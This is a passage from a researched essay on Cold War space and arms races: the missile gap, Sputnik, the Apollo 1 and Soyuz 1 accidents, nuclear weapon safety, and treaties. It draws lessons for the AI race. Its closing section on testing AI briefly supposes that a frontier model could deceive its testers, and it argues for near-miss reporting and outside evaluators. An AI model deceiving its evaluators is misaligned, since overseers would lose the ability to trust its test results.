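| Air Force, late 1957 | 1960 | 500 |
| CIA, late 1957 | 1960 | 100 |
| Air Force, 1960 | Mid-1961 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | Mid-1961 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Historians' later count | 1961 | 4 |

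The forecasts from 1957 appear in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and those from 1960 in the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force, which gave the highest numbers, would also have received most of the new missiles. At a forum recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traced the figure of 500 missiles to an earlier prediction of 500 Soviet bombers. When the CIA showed that the Soviets could not be building so many bombers, others concluded that they must be building missiles instead, and kept the number.

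Eisenhower doubted the gap because American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the photographs showed no preparations to deploy ICBMs. Revealing this would have helped him politically, but he refused to expose the flights.

Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. *Where the Missile Gap Went*, an article in the CIA's files, counts at least nine speeches in which he warned of it and concludes that he believed what he said. That is plausible, because reconnaissance planes had not covered the whole Soviet Union, and satellites did not rule out hidden missiles in Siberia until late 1961, as Day explains in *Of myths and missiles*. Kennedy had lower estimates available but chose the Air Force's. He won so narrowly that almost any issue could have made the difference, so nobody can say whether the missile gap did.

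The revised estimate of September 1961, reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief objected, believing there had been about 50 in the middle of the year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* cites the former official Daniel Ellsberg, who remembered the estimate as exactly four missiles, against about 40 American ones. The printed estimate does not match his memory, though Kaplan also gives four as the size of the actual force. The United States was ahead on all of these figures except the Air Force's.

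### Missiles ordered after the gap had vanished

The American build-up did not slow when the missile gap disappeared, as it should have if the gap had caused it. In January 1961 Kennedy ordered the armed forces to speed up "our entire missile program" (U.S. Naval Institute, 1961). A senior defence official later told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March he and his colleagues had concluded that the gap was in America's favour.

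On 28 March, in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), Kennedy nevertheless proposed expanding the planned fleet of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and doubling the capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. The United States eventually deployed 41 of the submarines and 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Kennedy now gave a different reason. Deterrence, he wrote, depended on having enough weapons that could survive a surprise attack, not on "a simple comparison of missiles on hand". Submarines could survive because they were hard to find, and he described the spare Minuteman capacity as insurance. This was a serious argument, and in March 1961 the intelligence was still uncertain. But the argument would have supported the same purchases with or without a gap, which suggests that the gap was more useful for winning an election than for choosing weapons. Kennedy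 also used the phrase "arms race" to argue for limits, calling for "an end to the arms race" in the same message that asked for more missiles.

Much of the missile programme also predated the alarm. Annual American spending on missiles had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, and by the time of the Gaither report the armed services were already developing Atlas, Titan, Polaris and Minuteman. This weakens the Bulletin's claim that a mistaken sprint brought ICBMs forward, though the sprint may have added to their number. The clearest effect of the panic under Eisenhower was an increase of about $2 billion in the defence budget, which he thought unnecessary but accepted under pressure.

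Soviet boasting about missiles backfired. Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number didn't matter as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. According to the historian Tim Naftali, who spoke at the same forum as Kaplan, Soviet records show that Khrushchev's government knew it was behind and feared an American attack. In late 1959 it decided to cut conventional forces and spend more on consumers. The bluff was meant to protect a weak country, but it gave American politicians a reason to arm against the Soviet Union, creating a security dilemma that owed more to rhetoric than to weapons.

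Advocates of firmness could reply that Khrushchev was pressing hard over Berlin while he bluffed, so a more relaxed American response might have invited more pressure. Naftali made the related point that, without good intelligence, a president could hardly tell voters that a threatening rival was only pretending.

### How much did Sputnik change?

Historians disagree about how sharp a break Sputnik was. In *The Heavens and the Earth*, McDougall argues that the Soviet Union reached space first because it was the world's first "technocracy", and that the United States quickly developed its own version of state-driven technology, with material and moral drawbacks. A 1985 Los Angeles Times review, *A Political Space Odyssey Gets Beyond ‘Gee Whizzes’*, described the result as a fundamental change in the relationship between government and science.

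Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge*, thinks time has vindicated Eisenhower's refusal to take hasty or extreme measures, but faults him for failing to reassure the public. *Eisenhower for Our Time* also portrays a restrained president, who made smaller concessions on defence and education than his critics wanted.

Setting out what existed before October 1957 makes the dispute easier to judge.

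| Programme | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Vanguard and a spy satellite in development | Explorer, the first American satellite, in orbit by February 1958 |
| Long-range missiles | Several in development | More money and larger planned numbers |
| Federal aid for education | Failed Senate bills and a plan to emphasise science | The 1958 act |
| NSF | Budget growing fast from a low base | Much larger increases |
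| Science advice | A committee outside the White House | A committee and a special assistant inside it |
| Civilian space agency | None | NASA |
| Landing people on the Moon | No commitment | Kennedy's 1961 pledge |

Most of the programmes existed before Sputnik and became larger or faster after it, which supports historians who stress continuity. Even McDougall gives chapters to the earlier missile and satellite decisions. His case is strongest for the Moon landing, which had no earlier commitment behind it, little public demand and, in Eisenhower's view, no military value. It is hard to see why Congress would have paid for it without the belief that the two countries were competing for prestige.

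The episode still doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because Sputnik also gave Americans new information about Soviet rockets, and Eisenhower and his critics were working from different facts. The title of the education act comes closest to a change in wording alone.

### The Genesis Mission and cuts to research

The government is again presenting science as a race, now with China. The order that launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in scientific research, compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to the mission. IANS's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) reports that Kratsios called the mission "the crown jewel of American AI for science", and that Republicans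 repeatedly defended it as a way to stay ahead of China.

The sum is less than a tenth of NASA's peak annual budget, adjusted for inflation. It also combines many agencies' commitments, some of which may only redirect existing grants. After Sputnik, Congress gave new money to both a single goal and general research. The Trump administration has promoted its chosen goal while trying to cut funding for much other research.

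For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut NASA's budget by about a quarter and the NSF's by more than half. Congress largely refused, and NASA's appropriation fell by less than 2%. In 2025 Congress had held the NSF at its 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. But the administration could reduce research without a new law. *US must innovate faster to counter China’s tech rise, lawmakers told* (Magnier, 2026) reports that Representative Kathy Castor, a Democrat, said the administration had cancelled or frozen more than 7,800 research grants while China overtook the United States in total research spending.

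Both parties now invoke the race with China to argue their side of the same budget disputes, as they do with chip exports. At the July hearing Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of helping China by "decimating the US research enterprise", while Kratsios said the country had to choose its priorities. Democrats also objected that the administration had dismissed scientific advisory bodies, whereas Eisenhower had responded to Sputnik by bringing his advisers into the White House.

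Commentators called the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 a Sputnik moment, but nothing like the NSF's 1959 budget increase followed. One likely reason is that private companies now pay for most frontier AI, whereas in 1957 the government paid for the rockets and looked to universities for the scientists it lacked. A politician can now promise to win the race by building data centres and removing rules, without offering universities anything.

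## Safety under schedule pressure in the Cold War races

Critics of racing in AI usually predict that hurried competitors will skip tests. The Cold War offers some evidence, because both races produced serious accidents and many of the investigation reports are now public.

### Testing the Saturn V all at once

In 1963 the Apollo programme was late and over budget. Its engineers planned to test the Saturn V, the three-stage rocket that would carry astronauts to the Moon, one stage at a time. According to *Original Apollo Saturn V Test Program*, three launches would qualify the stages in turn, and after more tests astronauts would first ride on the seventh rocket.

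George Mueller, NASA's new head of human spaceflight, thought testing the rocket one stage at a time was too slow to meet Kennedy's deadline. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, dated 31 October, Mueller (1963) told NASA's centres to fly all the stages and the Apollo spacecraft together from the start, and to make only two or three such flights before putting a crew on board. This "all-up" testing came from the arms race. Mueller had worked for a company that helped the Air Force develop the Minuteman missile, the first project to use the method.

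Wernher von Braun, whose team designed the Saturn V, recalls in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that his engineers were startled by the idea of all-up testing, which meant flying all the new stages together. They had learned not to introduce more than one major change between flights. If a rocket with one new stage fails, engineers know where to look. If all three stages are new and the lowest one explodes, they learn nothing about the other two. In Air & Space's *A&S Interview*, Mueller says von Braun's people tried to persuade a senior NASA official that all-up testing was foolish, but the official sent them back to argue with Mueller. Mueller admits in Missouri S&T's *George Mueller* that if it had failed, "the whole Apollo program and my reputation would have gone down the ...".

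The first Saturn V flight, in November 1967, succeeded. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. NASA dropped a planned third uncrewed flight, and in December the next Saturn V took the crew of Apollo 8 around the Moon.

A NASA history quoted in Bangor Daily News' *George Mueller, NASA engineer who helped enable moon landing, dies at 97* (2015) concludes that without all-up testing, the first landing could not have happened as early as 1969. The landing crew flew on the sixth Saturn V, which would still have been an uncrewed test under the original plan. The gamble worked, but one success is weak evidence of how likely it was to work. NASA risked only hardware and time on the early flights, but three lives on Apollo 8.

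### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were sealed inside an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad, rehearsing for a flight planned for February. The cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure, and many materials burn fiercely in it. A fire broke out, burst the cabin within about 15 seconds and soon used up the oxygen. The men suffocated on toxic gases.

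The crew could not get out because the hatch opened inwards and the pressure held it shut. Even without a fire, it took at least 90 seconds to open. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but feared it might open by accident in space. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, so no fire or medical team was standing by, and the first firefighters arrived after almost nine minutes.

The review board could not identify what started the fire, but its report, NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, gives an electrical arc in wiring near the floor as the most likely cause. The board found too much combustible material, poorly made and installed wiring, and leaks of flammable coolant. The manufacturer, North American Aviation, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make.

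The board did not name the schedule as a cause in any of its 11 findings. The closest finding concerns the test instructions. NASA issued 209 revised pages the evening before the test and four more on the morning itself, leaving staff too little time to learn them, but the board concluded that this did not contribute to the accident. *Apollo 204 Accident* (Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, 1968) blames "overconfidence and complacency". NASA had used pure oxygen throughout the Mercury and Gemini programmes without a disaster, and stopped seeing it as dangerous even though it had commissioned research on oxygen fires.

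A footnote in the Senate report suggests that the schedule mattered more than this. In November 1967 James Webb, the head of NASA, testified that some improvements in the redesigned spacecraft drew on knowledge that was available at the time of the fire but that NASA could not have used "without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of combustible material, though he did not make clear whether NASA had recognized that need before the fire or only afterwards. Either way, he admitted that NASA had put off some improvements to protect its schedule.

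North American Aviation, the spacecraft's manufacturer, was also under pressure. In late 1965 Apollo's programme director, General Samuel Phillips, had investigated the company's delays and poor management. In his report, quoted in *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, he expressed "little confidence" that the company would meet its commitments. NASA testified that these problems had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy pointed out that the company had been building the spacecraft that caught fire during Phillips's inspection, but they did not claim that the problems he found caused the fire.

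Haste may well explain some of the bad workmanship. It is a weaker explanation for the use of pure oxygen, which NASA regarded as routine and would probably have used even on a slower schedule.

### Who investigated NASA

Six of the eight members of the review board came from NASA. *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, notes that many reporters therefore doubted the full story would ever come out. The Senate committee judged the board objective because it had criticised NASA so heavily.

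NASA seems to have been open about the technical findings, but it was much less open about management. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the Phillips report in February 1967, officials replied that they knew of no such document. The committee eventually got it from an unofficial source. NASA could evidently find out why its spacecraft had burned, but it took a leak and a persistent senator to reveal that its managers had known about serious problems with the manufacturer for more than a year.

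### A 20-month delay and a landing on time

NASA severely restricted combustible material, designed a quick-opening hatch and classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. It kept pure oxygen for flight, at a much lower pressure, because adding a second gas would have created other risks. It also set up a flight safety office independent of the managers running the flights, and Congress ordered it to appoint an outside safety panel.

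In May 1967 Mueller expected the first crewed Apollo flight to slip by about a year. The flight took place in October 1968, 20 months after the date planned for Apollo 1. By the May hearing, NASA had raised its estimate of Apollo's total cost by $472 million, about 2%, mainly because of the delay.

The Senate committee found no fault with the postponement and wrote that safety should come first "even at the expense of target dates". It also defended having a deadline, arguing that the programme would otherwise take ever more time and money. Brooke and Percy went further in accepting delay and said that a landing in the 1970s would be no disaster.

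Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, five months before the deadline. All-up testing accepted more risk on uncrewed rocket flights, but it meant the rocket was ready by the time the spacecraft was. This helped give NASA time to redesign the cabin to make it safer.

### Soyuz 1

In April 1967, less than three months after the Apollo 1 fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov on the first crewed flight of its new Soyuz spacecraft. Three more cosmonauts were to follow a day later in a second ship and dock with his.

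The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, a history based on memoirs, diaries and recordings of Komarov's radio conversations, shows that his spacecraft, Soyuz 1, wasn't ready. All three uncrewed test flights had gone wrong, yet most of the designers advised going straight to a crewed one. In orbit, one of the solar panels failed to open and a sensor fogged up. Controllers cancelled the planned launch of a second spacecraft and ordered Komarov to return.

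During the descent, a small parachute was supposed to pull out the main one, but the main parachute jammed in its container. The reserve then tangled with the small parachute, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres per hour.

The official commission concluded that cabin air pressure had squeezed the container and trapped the parachute. The Space Review also reports an unofficial explanation. Factory workers had supposedly baked the heat shield's resin without covering the parachute containers, which left their insides rough and sticky. By either explanation, the second ship had the same fault, and its crew would almost certainly have died too.

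If the official explanation is right, the earlier failures had hidden the fault.

| Test | What happened | Why it did not reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| November 1966 | The ship blew up on its way back from orbit | It never used its parachute |
| December 1966 | The launch failed and an explosion wrecked the pad | The ship never left the ground |
| February 1967 | The ship came down in a lake with a hole in its heat shield | The hole let the pressure equalise |
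| At least four drop tests | The parachute opened | Investigators put it down to chance |

Another uncrewed flight would have had a good chance of exposing the parachute problem on Soyuz 1. The accident is therefore stronger evidence than Apollo 1 that rushing can cause deaths by cutting testing short. However, none of the three officials known to have opposed the launch suspected the parachute.

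Much of the popular story about political pressure is false. In the book *Starman*, Komarov's fellow cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin sent a warning through a KGB officer, which his superiors suppressed, and Komarov died cursing the people who had sent him up. *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* reports that historians consider this account grossly inaccurate. The space historian Asif Siddiqi, quoted in Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov*, points out that the plan for the docking mission dated from 1965 and was not a whim of the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Nobody could have heard Komarov's last words, because the antenna he needed was in the lines of the parachute that never opened.

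The Soviet programme was under real pressure to fly. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, during which NASA had completed ten Gemini missions, and the Soviet leadership wanted a success to celebrate on May Day. The chief designer, Vasily Mishin, said in 1990 that superiors had always hurried his team, though he denied that deadlines had caused mistakes. Cosmonauts also wanted to fly. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* cites notes in which Mishin describes Komarov pressing for an end to uncrewed tests. A month before the launch, the head of cosmonaut training told Warsaw Radio that haste had killed the Apollo crew and that the Soviets were in no such hurry.

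Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party official in charge of the space programme, had reportedly pushed for the launch, and he also ran the investigation. The public learned only that the parachute lines had twisted. The parachute's chief designer lost his job, although the unofficial explanation would have cleared his institute. But the repairs would have helped whichever explanation was right. Engineers enlarged the parachute container, made it cone-shaped and polished its walls. Cosmonauts flew again in October 1968, the same month as the Apollo astronauts.

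### Nuclear weapons that must always work and never go off by accident

A Moon rocket has to work once, on a date its operators choose, while a nuclear weapon has to be ready at any moment for years without ever exploding by accident. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, calls the weapon's requirements the "always/never" problem in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads.

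In the early years of the arms race, crews kept a bomb's nuclear core separate until shortly before use, so a plane crash could not set off a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States began building the core into the weapon, which made bombs quicker to use but made their safety depend on switches.

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb went through almost every step of its normal arming sequence and came down on its parachute. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe. Short circuits had turned on such switches in other planes. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) adds that the crash turned the other bomb's switch to "armed".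 That bomb was not close to exploding, because its parachute had not opened and the impact had broken the switch's contacts.

### Why the armed services resisted safety devices

Any part that can stop a weapon from firing by accident can also stop it from firing in a war. In the late 1950s Sandia proposed sensors that would let a missile's warhead arm only after detecting the conditions of a real flight. The Army objected that another switch would make the missile less reliable.

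Suppose, for illustration, that one crash in 1,000 accidentally closes a switch, and that the switch fails to close one time in 1,000 when it should. With two independent switches in a row, the chance that a crash closes both falls to one in a million, while the chance of a dud only doubles, to about one in 500. That is an excellent trade for anyone worried about accidents, but an officer responsible for hitting targets mainly sees the extra duds.

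Pride also played a part. National Security Archive (2022) reports that Sandia staff called the sensors "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. The military was sometimes right, though. In 1959 General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers, wanted to remove the cords that crews used to pull out a bomb's safety pins. His reasons were mainly operational, but at Goldsboro those cords pulled out the pins as the plane broke up.

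Kennedy overruled the doubters on coded locks for nuclear weapons. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying these "permissive links" for weapons in NATO commands. The locks guarded against unauthorised use, particularly where allied troops had access to the weapons, but did little to make a bomb safer in a crash. The services came to accept them partly because they could spread locked weapons across more bases in a crisis without losing control of them.

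In 1968, Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set limits on the chance that faulty components would cause a nuclear explosion. In normal conditions, the limit was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. Once an accident had happened, the limit was one in a million, so designers could not meet the standard by assuming that planes rarely crashed.

No one could test enough bombs in enough crashes to measure such small probabilities, so Sandia's engineers designed weapons around parts whose behaviour they understood. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators. Special switches respond only to signals that an accident is very unlikely to produce, and other essential parts are meant to fail early in a fire, making the bomb inoperable.

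Older weapons stayed in service without these features. In 1974 Sandia asked the government to retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon, and got "mostly delaying actions". Some officials reacted angrily when Sandia's engineers showed them circuit boards that had melted in fires. Senior officials reasoned that more studies and gradual improvement were enough because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. NASA had trusted pure oxygen on similar reasoning.

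The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that scientists had surprised the Pentagon and the Energy Department by telling senators that one type of missile should be removed from bombers on alert. By the end of that year the defense secretary had banned the practice in peacetime. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), an expert panel's report, found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade while the weapons programme gave priority to military requirements and new production.

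### Whether the type of race mattered

NASA's engineers fixed their spacecraft in 20 months, while Sandia's waited many years for some of their recommendations to be adopted. This difference does not show that space races are safer than arms races. The Soviet space programme was about as secretive as a weapons programme, yet it corrected Soyuz as quickly as NASA corrected Apollo, because a dead crew stops a programme whether or not the public knows why. At Goldsboro nothing exploded, so officials could treat that as proof that the safeguards worked. Newspapers reported the crash, but according to *Document reveals 1961 nuclear close call over North Carolina*, the Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, and the public did not see Jones's memo until 2013.

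Two other bomber crashes in the same arms race, near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, scattered radioactive material on foreign soil and drew international press coverage. The day after the Thule crash, the United States permanently stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. It had continued the flights after the Goldsboro crash, even though that accident came closer to a nuclear explosion. Publicity was not the only reason for the change, since missiles had made the flights less necessary by 1968.

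Quick repairs therefore seem to have depended more on whether the failure was visible than on the type of race. Outside investigators mattered more for slower management problems, such as NASA's handling of its contractor and the Pentagon's neglect of old weapons. Ustinov's commission could redesign a parachute container, but it was very unlikely to blame Ustinov for rushing the launch.

The type of race still had an indirect effect, because it influenced how much officials hid. Sandia's experts warned in 1959 that public reaction to an accidental explosion could lead to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". That fear gives a government in an arms race a reason to hide near misses. A race for prestige can encourage either openness or secrecy, since the United States let the world watch its launches while the Soviet Union concealed its failures to protect its image.

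These few cases come from real races between two very different political systems, so they can't show what would happen if politicians merely described AI as a space race or an arms race. But if the arms race frame does make secrecy more acceptable, it could weaken safety even where it doesn't reduce support for testing.

### What this means for testing AI

Many AI failures will resemble Goldsboro more than Apollo 1. If a frontier model deceives its testers or nearly helps someone make a weapon, there is no visible damage, and the developer may be the only one who knows. If a law requires tests but lets companies keep the results to themselves, regulators would not learn of such cases. The law would have to require developers to report near misses as well as disasters.

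The Phillips report suggests that investigators also need access to internal documents that show what managers knew and when. The 1990 panel proposed teams that would challenge weapon designs and could take unresolved disputes directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. An AI equivalent would be outside evaluators who could go to the government if a company's managers ignored them. They would have to check what each test had covered, since three failed Soyuz flights revealed nothing about the parachute.

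Sandia's solution will be harder to copy. Its engineers could justify claiming odds of one in a million because they knew how a switch or a barrier behaves in a fire. Nobody yet understands the inner workings of frontier models that well, so developers must rely more on testing how the models behave, which can't rule out very rare failures.

Developers have their own always/never problem, because a filter that blocks dangerous requests will also block some legitimate ones. Customers complain about wrongly blocked requests every day, but a catastrophic misuse may never have happened. A company that judges its filters by complaints will tend to loosen them, for much the same reason that the Army did not want another switch.

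## Treaties and joint missions during the Cold War races

A space race seems to leave more room for cooperation than an arms race, because rivals can share a trip to the Moon much more easily than a missile force. The United States and the Soviet Union ran both races at once and negotiated over both, so the dates and terms of their agreements offer a rough test of this belief.

| Date | Agreement | Main promise |
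|---|---|---|
| June 1962 | Scientific exchange in space | Share some satellite data and run a radio experiment |
| June 1963 | Hotline | Keep a direct link open between the two governments |
| August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water |
| January 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | No nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon |
| May 1972 | Space cooperation agreement | Dock an American and a Soviet spacecraft in 1975 |
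| May 1972 | Missile defence treaty and missile freeze | Limit defences for good and missile launchers for five years |

### Weather data and a balloon satellite

In March 1962 Kennedy proposed several joint space projects to Khrushchev, who replied favourably within two weeks. By June, Hugh Dryden of NASA and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had settled on three. The two countries would exchange weather data from satellites, coordinate satellite launches to map the Earth's magnetic field, and bounce radio signals off Echo II, an American balloon satellite.

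Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave up much in their arrangements to cooperate in space. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, passed on the president's approval in *Bilateral Talks Concerning US-USSR Cooperation in Outer Space Activities* (1962). The attached State Department report called the arrangements "quite limited in scope" and warned against letting other countries overestimate their significance. The arrangements didn't need inspectors, because each side would notice if the other's data failed to arrive.

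The military rivalry still disrupted cooperation. Apollo Explorer's copy of *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of its work with the Soviets, records that Kennedy suspended the deal during the Cuban missile crisis in October. The two governments did not announce the deal until December.

By March 1965 the joint projects had produced little. The Echo II signals had travelled in only one direction, and a weather link between Moscow and Maryland had been running for a few months. Dryden told Congress that this was "limited coordination of programs and exchange of information rather than true cooperation". According to Apollo Explorer, he added that the Soviets had ignored every proposal that would have let Americans see Soviet hardware.

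Rockets and spacecraft had obvious military uses, even when they were built for a civilian programme. In a January 1964 letter held by the National Security Archive, James Webb, the head of NASA, called space technology "in some measure interchangeable" with military technology.

### Kennedy's offer to share the Moon

In June 1961, within two weeks of asking Congress to fund Apollo, Kennedy first suggested to Khrushchev that their countries go to the Moon together. Smithsonian magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025) reports that Khrushchev said no, then "Why not?", and finally that disarmament would have to come first.

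On 20 September 1963 Kennedy publicly proposed a joint Moon mission to the Soviet Union in a speech at the United Nations, asking why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition". He did not say how the two countries would divide the work or check that each was doing its share. If the Soviets had accepted, the United States would have given up its chance to get there first, and the Soviet Union would have had to give up some of its secrecy.

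Two days earlier Kennedy had discussed Apollo with Webb in private. The JFK Library (2011) released a recording in which he worries that the Moon landing looks like "a stunt" and is too expensive. Unless the Russians did something spectacular, he said, the only defence was to "put a national security rather than a prestige label on this". In the same week, Kennedy considered presenting Apollo to Americans as a military asset and offered to share it with the Soviet Union, though the programme itself had not changed. This is a clear case of a politician choosing a frame to justify a decision already made.

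Bundy took a similarly practical view of rivalry and cooperation in a memo to Kennedy on the day of the recorded meeting. He wrote that if the two countries cooperated, "the pressure comes off", and the White House could say that its crash effort had made the Soviets willing to cooperate.

Historians and former advisers give several reasons for Kennedy's offer. John Logsdon sees it as the next step after the test ban in a strategy for peace that grew out of the missile crisis, according to The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo*. Arthur Schlesinger, the adviser who drafted the passage, remembered adding it on speculation and thinking "what the hell". Theodore Sorensen, another adviser, thought Apollo's cost may have played a part, according to The Space Review's *Murdering Apollo*. Kennedy followed up on the offer in CIA's *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters* (1963),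 an order dated ten days before his death, in which he told Webb to prepare specific proposals, including some for lunar landings.

The Soviet government never formally replied. Bundy (1964) told President Johnson in February that the United States was still seeking an answer, and Webb reported in April that none had come. Khrushchev's son Sergei later wrote that his father had been fairly receptive, but that the idea ended with Kennedy's death, partly because the commanders of the Soviet missile forces firmly opposed it.

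A joint landing would have been hard to arrange in any case. Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's crewed spaceflight centre, said he trembled "at the thought of the integration problems". Alton Frye, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, estimated in 1964 that truly combining the two countries' hardware would delay a landing well into the 1970s and cost more than going alone. The Soviet Union did not approve a crewed landing programme until August 1964, so for the first three years only the United States had officially entered the race to land people on the Moon.

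### Congress forbids a joint landing

Kennedy's offer alarmed some of Apollo's strongest supporters. Representative Olin Teague, who chaired the House subcommittee on human spaceflight, asked whether the president had abandoned the goal of landing by 1970 and told his staff he would as soon cooperate with "any rattlesnake in Texas". Another House subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's $5.7 billion budget request to $4.2 billion.

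In December 1963 Congress barred NASA from spending its appropriation on a crewed Moon landing with any other country unless Congress consented, and it repeated the rule in NASA's spending laws through fiscal year 1966. The restriction was easy to enforce because Congress controlled the money, and it somewhat limited the president's freedom to negotiate. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Independent Offices Appropriation Act* (1963), President Johnson called it "undesirable in principle" but said it would have no practical effect, since there was no chance of a joint landing that fiscal year.

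Here the space race frame made cooperation harder. The White House had asked Congress to pay for beating the Soviets, and a shared landing would have removed that reason. Frye observed at the time that Kennedy's talk of cooperation may have weakened his case for Apollo's budget. The budget was under pressure for other reasons too. Congress had been pressing NASA over costs since early 1962, and rumours that the Soviets had dropped out of the race also encouraged cuts.

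### The hotline and the test ban

While the joint expedition made no progress, the two governments were reaching agreements about nuclear weapons. During the missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 their diplomats agreed to set up a direct teletype link, which became known as the hotline. The link did not require either country to give up weapons or reveal secrets, and operators could check it by sending test messages.

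The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow in August 1963 by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries could no longer test very large bombs in the open air, or find out by experiment how a nuclear explosion high above the ground would affect incoming missiles. At a meeting that October, an official from the American government's arms control agency pointed out that the treaty also prohibited Orion, a proposed American spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions.

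Underground tests remained legal so long as no radioactive debris crossed the border. The main obstacle to a complete ban was inspection. An underground test can look like a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. They had reduced their demand to about seven visits a year, but the Soviets offered only two or three and regarded inspectors as spies. Explosions in the air were much easier to detect from a distance, using fallout-sampling aircraft and other instruments, so each country could check the partial ban itself.

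The treaty's preamble called for a disarmament agreement that would end "the armaments race", which made the arms race frame a reason for restraint. But the treaty did not end the race or even slow testing. Both superpowers exploded more nuclear devices after 1963 than before, and nearly all the later explosions were underground.

### Keeping bombs out of orbit

In his speech at the United Nations, Kennedy also accepted a Soviet suggestion to negotiate a ban on nuclear weapons in spacecraft, as the news agency reporter Merriman Smith (1963) noted in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*. Twenty-seven days later, the General Assembly adopted a resolution against placing such weapons in orbit. Of the two space proposals Kennedy made to the Soviet Union in that speech, only the one about weapons got an answer.

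Agreement had taken years to reach. According to the history in the State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Soviets had refused to limit military uses of space unless the United States also removed its missile bases abroad. They dropped this condition after the test ban.

American officials also had to decide what they were willing to give up. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep the right to put small nuclear weapons in orbit. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that "weapons of mass destruction" had to include all nuclear weapons, or the United States "had better not go into the arrangement at all". Kennedy preferred a resolution to a formal agreement because a resolution would avoid trouble in Congress. Much of the meeting was about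 definitions, withdrawal and how to handle legislators, and nobody in the record argued over whether the country was in a space race or an arms race.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, while both were trying to land people on the Moon. The treaty prohibits stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and territorial claims on the Moon. Countries must help astronauts in distress and pay for damage their spacecraft cause.

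The United States and the Soviet Union made real but modest concessions in the Outer Space Treaty. The Americans had proposed rules only for the Moon and other celestial bodies, but accepted the Soviet proposal to cover all of space. Both countries gave up the option of putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither seems to have badly wanted, since missiles on the ground were easier to control and aim. They kept their military satellites, and the treaty does not stop a nuclear missile from passing through space on its way to a target.

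The treaty requires countries to open their Moon bases to visitors from other parties, after reasonable notice and on a reciprocal basis, but it provides no such inspection of satellites. American officials accepted this because they judged that their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit, and because the Joint Chiefs did not want foreign inspectors. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, suggested that a few objects in orbit were no great threat, but that 100 to 500 would be a reason to worry. This was the best argument for relying on tracking, because tracking would have detected any violation large enough to matter.

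The provisions on cooperation are much weaker. Governments agree to share information "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable" and to consider requests to watch each other's launches. So even during the space race, the agreement that lasted was largely about weapons and territory. The treaty had 115 parties in June 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*.

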